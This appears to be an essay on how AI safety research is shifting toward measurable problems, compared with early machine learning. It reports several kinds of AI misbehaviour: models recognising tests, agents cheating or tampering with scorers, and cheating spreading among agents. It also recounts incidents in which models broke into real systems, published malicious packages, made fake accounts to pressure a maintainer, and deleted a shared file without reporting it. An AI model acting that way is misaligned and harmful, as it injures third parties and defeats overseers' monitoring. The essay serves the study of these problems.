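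The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. By 2025 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of its founders, had become doubtful. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no way to reach a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

Late that year Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and others on the DeepMind team explained their new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. They now looked for problems that directly affect whether AGI goes well, chose the ones that suited their skills, and measured progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task stands in for a safety goal and can be tested on today's models. They called on other researchers in companies and universities to join them.

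Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic. A Claude Sonnet model could sometimes recognise that it was in a test, so its good behaviour there might not carry over to real use. Researchers can try to remove this awareness by steering, which in its basic form works as follows:

1. They record the model's internal activity on texts that look like tests and on texts that look like ordinary use.
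2. They subtract the second average from the first, which leaves a pattern associated with tests.
3. They subtract some multiple of this pattern from the model's activity while it takes a safety test.
4. They check whether it now behaves worse.

This simple method worked better than more complicated ones. Without a shared task for comparing methods, researchers might well have kept using the complicated ones.

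*The pragmatic interpretability trap* replies that judging the work by a chosen metric is "quietly broken", while admitting that it is hard to win support for slow basic research when people expect powerful AI soon. The steering example shows how a metric could mislead. If the model behaves worse after the subtraction, it may have stopped suspecting a test, or the subtraction may have damaged its judgement in general. The test score falls either way. Subtracting random patterns of the same size is a useful check, but a full answer requires knowing what the pattern represents, which is the kind of question the DeepMind team had moved away from.

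In a broader objection that they call provocative, a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Their example is Newton, who could not have predicted what a theory of mechanics would change before he had one, and who would have done even worse if he had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The comparison explains why a field should not put everyone on proxy tasks, but it is less helpful to someone choosing a project, because most research that looks unpromising does not lead to a breakthrough as important as mechanics.

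Basic research also continued. Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) returned to studying individual neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author, had also worked on the 2016 agenda. They compared neurons with the features that sparse autoencoders find and concluded that the neurons are equally sparse, meaning that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than features. They then built a way to trace that computation from neuron to neuron. The result weakens a main reason for building autoencoders, though it does not mean that a person can interpret every neuron. A team that only asked which tool did best on a safety task might never have made the comparison.

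Arora and colleagues also relied on measurement, but they measured how concisely neurons describe the network, while DeepMind's proxy tasks measure whether a description is useful. So the disagreement in interpretability is mostly about which to measure first, and how long a researcher may go without evidence that a description is useful.

### Cheating as a measured property

A public site now ranks AI models on reward hacking, the second problem on the 2016 list. The site, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares models on seventeen safety benchmarks. One of them, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

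Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case. Someone asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Other forms of cheating include tampering with the program that scores the task. The rates for some of the twenty models were:

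| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which nearly reaches the figures for both GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers.

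Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks, but the concern is about more serious ones. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the argument that a model that cheats when little is at stake may behave worse when more is. As some support, Faisal cites Anthropic's finding in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

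Cheating also seems to be the kind of problem that *Safetywashing* recommends working on, one that greater capability will not solve. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. Models searched the internet for solutions and attacked unrelated systems. When users challenged them, the models called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time. CyberScoop adds that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the institute's researchers blamed training techniques. If training is the cause, developers can address the problem, and a published ranking gives them a reason to do so.

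A ranking of agents tested alone can still miss much of the risk. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had passed, 94% copied it. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems.

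If each agent in a team of ten has a 1% chance of cheating unprompted, at least one will do so in about 9.6% of teams. If the agents all see one another's work and 94% copy any cheat they see, nearly all the others in those teams will cheat too, raising the average cheating rate from 1% to about 9%. Teams of agents are already common. By Faisal's account, the attack on Hugging Face in July involved about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

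### Progress on scored and unscored risks

The cheating scores support those who want safety research to concentrate on measurable problems. The cheating rate of Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all cheat much less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash is not a direct predecessor of every Gemini 4 model, so only part of that gap may be improvement. Customers can now choose a model partly by how often it cheats, which nobody could do in 2016.

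Measurable problems should also attract recruits. A student who doubted MIRI's ideal agents could still write a program that avoids breaking vases and publish the result at a machine learning conference. But the evidence that recruitment depends on measurable problems is mixed. Interpretability grew to hundreds of researchers while its main aim was still ambitious reverse-engineering, so an exciting question can evidently attract people without a benchmark. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* put the number working full-time on the pragmatic version at only 30 to 60.

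Critics can point to the history of scalable oversight, where researchers worked on a convenient data set instead of the problem itself. *Safetywashing* also describes how ordinary capability work can come to count as safety work because a well-known safety researcher did it, a company wants good publicity, or an applicant wants a grant meant for safety. A benchmark whose scores rise with capability makes this easier because it provides a number to quote.

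Some of the most serious risks are also hard to measure because they are rare. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A company that runs a million tasks a day could then see up to 3,000 serious failures daily. The estimate is less reliable if the model can recognise tests, because it may fail only outside them.

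OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that "we cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." Besides using fixed tests, the company monitors models during training and use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. This approach is broader than the benchmark culture of the 1990s, in which reviewers rarely asked whether a good score meant anything outside the data set.

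OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders check its measurements. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research organisation Transluce, describes a plan for Transluce staff to work at OpenAI for six weeks and examine how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Such a check can find poor measures of known problems but is less likely to find a problem that nobody has described yet.

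Measurement has helped research on reward hacking the most, where researchers understood the failure clearly before they had a benchmark for it. Theorists were discussing agents that seize control of their own rewards before 2016, the 2016 agenda made the problem concrete, and the ranking came ten years later. In scalable oversight, researchers adopted available tests of reading and science before they had a good way to pose the problem. Safety research is therefore going through its own, incomplete reorientation. If funders stop paying for work that has no score, they will also cut off the supply of ideas for future benchmarks.

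## How safety research differs from early machine learning

Safety research has begun to favour problems whose results researchers can score, as machine learning did around 1990. The last step of the argument is the prediction that the rest of that history will repeat itself, and that safety research will lose its place or keep it only by changing its goals. This follows only if the two fields are alike in the ways that led to the earlier outcome.

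### How to judge an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy infers from the features two cases share that a further feature of one will also appear in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

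In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments as a table with a column for each case. For safety research the table might look like this:

| Machine learning, 1987–1997 | Safety research now |
|---|---|
| Funders and reviewers rewarded measured accuracy | Customers and investors reward capable products |
| Readable rules and models of human learning were hard to score | Hidden deception and the control of future systems are hard to score |
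| Researchers could change problems and stay in the field | Researchers can change problems and keep "safety" in their job titles |
| The goals that were hard to score lost their place | *The safety goals that are hard to score will lose theirs* |

In Hesse's table, the rows show similarities between the known case and the new one, and the columns show causal connections within each case. She wanted the shared features to be observable, and she required them to be causally connected to the outcome in the known case. She also rejected an analogy if an essential cause was shown to be missing from the new case. Under Paul Bartha's 2010 account, anyone using an analogy must first state how the outcome came about in the known case, then look for differences that would break that connection in the new one.

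Counting the similarities between two cases can lead to the wrong conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and Mars today is frozen too. But Mars was a better candidate for life 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer and so less like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder.

Safety researchers could make the same mistake with the history of neural networks, by taking encouragement from any resemblance to Rosenblatt's successors, who were few, unfashionable and short of money before their approach succeeded. Those conditions were obstacles, and neural networks came back because they beat other methods at tasks their opponents cared about, once there was enough data and computing power.

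The causal connection is clearer for goals that lost priority. Academics came to care less about readability, but it survived as a goal in the pneumonia project, where doctors could insist on it. This is fairly good evidence that a goal loses priority when it takes a lot of work to measure and nobody with power over the result needs it.

John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that no general scheme can settle which analogies are good, because each one depends on facts about its own subject. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy. Pietsch offers a useful rule of thumb in *A causal approach to analogy*, that a prediction by analogy holds if the differences between the cases do not affect the outcome. Several differences between safety research and early machine learning do affect the outcome, though not all of them favour safety.

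### A single history, mostly told by survivors

The usual textbook advice is that an argument from analogy is stronger when several analogies support the same conclusion, and weaker the less people know about either case. This argument relies on one field in one period, and the people who describe it mostly belonged to groups that did well. Mitchell, Dietterich and Hinton all became leaders of machine learning. Olazaran interviewed both sides of the perceptron dispute, but few people seek out the members of a research programme that left a field and then died out.

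Comebacks look more common than they are when historians cover a larger share of the successes than of the failures. Suppose twenty approaches fall out of favour and two return. If historians write about both of those but only three of the eighteen that disappeared, a reader will see two comebacks in five cases and estimate the chance of a comeback at 40%, when it was 10%.

An analogy can also shape the evidence people collect for it. The historian Nancy Stepan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that people may "construct… data that conform to it". Someone who expects safety research to be displaced will probably count every reorganisation at OpenAI as an example, and may not notice that AI companies also break up capability teams.

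### A requirement on every method

Statistical learning was a rival method for reaching AI's existing goals. IBM's statistical speech recogniser did the same job as the rule-based programs, so when one did it better, customers could drop the other. Safety, by contrast, is a requirement that applies to whichever method succeeds. A customer who wants software written will not buy a proof that a model is harmless instead, and a safety team does not replace the capability team by doing its own work well.

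The difference weakens the more hopeful reading of the history, in which safety researchers correspond to the statistical learners. It also means safety researchers may have to start again when the technology changes. Backpropagation was still useful 25 years after researchers adopted it, but the methods for inspecting an expert system's rules were of little help with a neural network.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since training from human feedback was both a safety method and a better way to build a product. A field can also abandon a goal that it once treated as a requirement. Machine learning dropped Michalski's comprehensibility postulate even though it applied to every learning program.

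Outsiders can impose a requirement more easily than a method. It would have made little sense for a legislature in 1970 to order AI laboratories to use neural networks, but a legislature can sensibly order every developer to test for certain dangers, and the order will still apply if the next generation of models works differently.

### Success that leaves no trace

The benefit of a safeguard is harder to see than an improvement in an early learning program, which showed up as a higher score. When a safeguard works, often nothing happens, and often nothing would have happened without it. Suppose a safeguard halves a company's yearly risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without an accident rises from 82% to 90%. The company can hardly tell from ten years without an accident whether the safeguard did anything, and a manager looking for savings can reasonably ask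 what it is for.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by eliciting the harmful behavior in a safe setting. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during four cybersecurity tests. Its researchers then tested several models in simulations of those circumstances. In one simulation, Anthropic reports, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

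Those figures resemble an ordinary benchmark result, but they are harder to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might behave better in a real environment, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a related disagreement between Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had an incident of its own. Both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models noticing the test. Bell Laboratories did not have this problem with handwritten digits, which are the same inside a test set as outside it.

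Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how severe the problem was. None had combined signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet in an exercise that had no permitted solution. A machine learning researcher who chose a poor test set in 1990 could publish a misleading table, whereas this missing test was one reason nobody expected the models to attack strangers.

### What state laws require

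No law supported the excluded neural network researchers, but several now support safety researchers. The first to take effect was California's SB 53, in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

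New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

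These laws affect the forecast because they give companies a reason to keep some safety staff regardless of what customers want. They create steady work for people who can write a framework, run the tests it specifies and check the records afterwards. An auditor can find out whether and when a company tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons, and what the score was, but cannot certify that a model has no hidden goals, because researchers have no accepted test for that. Audit requirements do little for someone with an unproven idea about supervising systems more capable than people.

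SB 53 covers more than misuse. It counts a model that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe, alongside one that helps people make weapons. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This gives companies a legal reason to study deception, but a weak one, because a company with poor detection methods will find less deception to report.

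The 2026 break-ins seem to fit the definition badly, since Anthropic found no attempt to conceal them and no one has reported an injury. Yet they led to new published research on alignment within three months, and it is not obvious that any duty in these statutes would have led to as much.

### Research after the cyber-test incidents

All four of Anthropic's incidents began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a target computer. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left it open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

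Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had really taken the internet for a simulation, as its written reasoning repeatedly stated. They used a method called resampling:

1. They took the record of the incident up to a chosen point.
2. They edited the evidence in it, for example to make the surroundings look more obviously real.
3. They ran the model onwards from there many times and compared its actions with the original ones.

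Clearer evidence made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first attributed the break-ins mainly to a mistaken belief, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task. One of Anthropic's new monitoring programs, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the incident because it also accepted Mythos 5's explanation.

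Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate experiment that looked for causes of the real incidents. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that it could pass by cheating. In later simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with the program that scored it. None of the company's ordinary models went as far in the same simulations. Anthropic thinks cheating in training probably contributed to the real incidents but does not consider it the only cause.

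AISI's incident came to light on July 28. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, deliberately giving them internet access. The report says that in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those ten runs to Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. The other models account for the remaining one, out of 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

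The institute had been testing whether criminals could use such models for cyberattacks, but ended up studying why a model had attacked on its own. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

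Incidents therefore create a demand for alignment research that misuse laws do not, and one company's incident can prompt another to investigate. Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. But this demand is limited to research on failures that have already happened and been noticed. Anthropic's initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents, and a later search covered about 481 million. Its new tests include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, which is a sensible addition but closely resembles the last accident. Nobody has yet had an incident with a system too capable for people to supervise, so incidents have not created a demand for research on such systems.

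### Access to the newest models

Neural network researchers who left AI could continue their work in psychology or engineering departments with fairly cheap equipment and without anyone's permission. Anyone studying why Mythos 5 attacked strangers needs access to the model, and preferably to its internal activity and training records, all of which Anthropic controls.

Outsiders can negotiate for access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four break-ins. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to any extension.

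METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an earlier result of such access, shows its limits. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason that many safety researchers would accept, but it leaves readers unable to check the conclusions.

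The difference from early machine learning is smaller than it looks, because outsiders then also lacked the computing power they needed. Much safety research also needs no special access. Theorists can work on paper, and interpretability researchers can study models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could analyse it. If models from several companies share a fault, as AISI found, work on an available model may well apply to a private one.

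Access matters most for questions about the newest systems, such as whether a particular model is safe to release. Researchers studying those questions may have no equivalent of Widrow's move to electrical engineering, because they would lose access to the model if they left the company.

### Government institutes as a refuge

A government institute could in principle give safety researchers both independence from AI companies and access to their models. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart in the Commerce Department soon afterwards. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025.

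The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February of that year. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department directed it to develop voluntary standards with industry, test for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assess foreign AI systems.

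UK AISI's renaming affected alignment research in Britain less than the new name might suggest. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with about £15 million for outside researchers. One of the project's partners was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which had supported Hinton's neural network programme in 2004. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), a study of the Mythos 5 incident, argues that alignment failures matter beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to work for long periods without supervision.

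The American centre's instructions readily cover research on whether a model would help a terrorist, as well as comparisons between American and Chinese models. They leave less room for theories of how to control systems that do not exist yet, because it is hard to present that work as addressing a demonstrable risk. The American and British institutes' priorities have thus diverged, and a researcher seeking a public institution for such work would find a better one in London than in Washington.

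Even the British institute is an insecure refuge for safety research, because ministers can change its purpose again and companies decide how much to show it. The Canadian programme had been running for eight years before a neural network won the ImageNet contest, which is a long time for a public body to support unfashionable research through changes of government. Nonprofits could also shelter safety research. METR aims to produce what its *Progress Report* (2025) calls the first comprehensive assessments of the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry. It does not depend on a minister, but it needs donors and the companies' cooperation.

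### How much time there may be

The leading American groups gave up on training networks with several layers in the mid-1960s, about twenty years before backpropagation succeeded. The people who kept working on the problem had no deadline, because nothing terrible would happen if they took longer.

METR measures the pace of AI by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour for the best models in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon after $t$ months will be

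$$27 \times 2^{t/3.6} \text{ hours}$$

A year from now that would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 131 days.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, points out that equal multiples do not always mean equal progress. Tasks of two minutes and thirty minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so the rise from three minutes to thirty was much easier than the rise from thirty minutes to five hours. Current models are well past thirty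 minutes.

Ramez Naam doubts that the benchmark is a good guide to performance on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, however, a 33-fold error amounts to only about five doublings, or a year and a half. More importantly, Naam claims that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, safety researchers have considerably longer than the benchmark suggests.

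Evidence also suggests that research is speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He is less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterwards, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas.

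Suppose dangerous systems are eight years away and a line of safety research needs six years. If the pace of capabilities progress doubles, the danger is four years away, and the research will finish two years late unless AI speeds it up too. AI may well speed up safety research, but probably unevenly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If these weaknesses last, AI will help most with safety work that already has a metric, and least with deciding what to measure.
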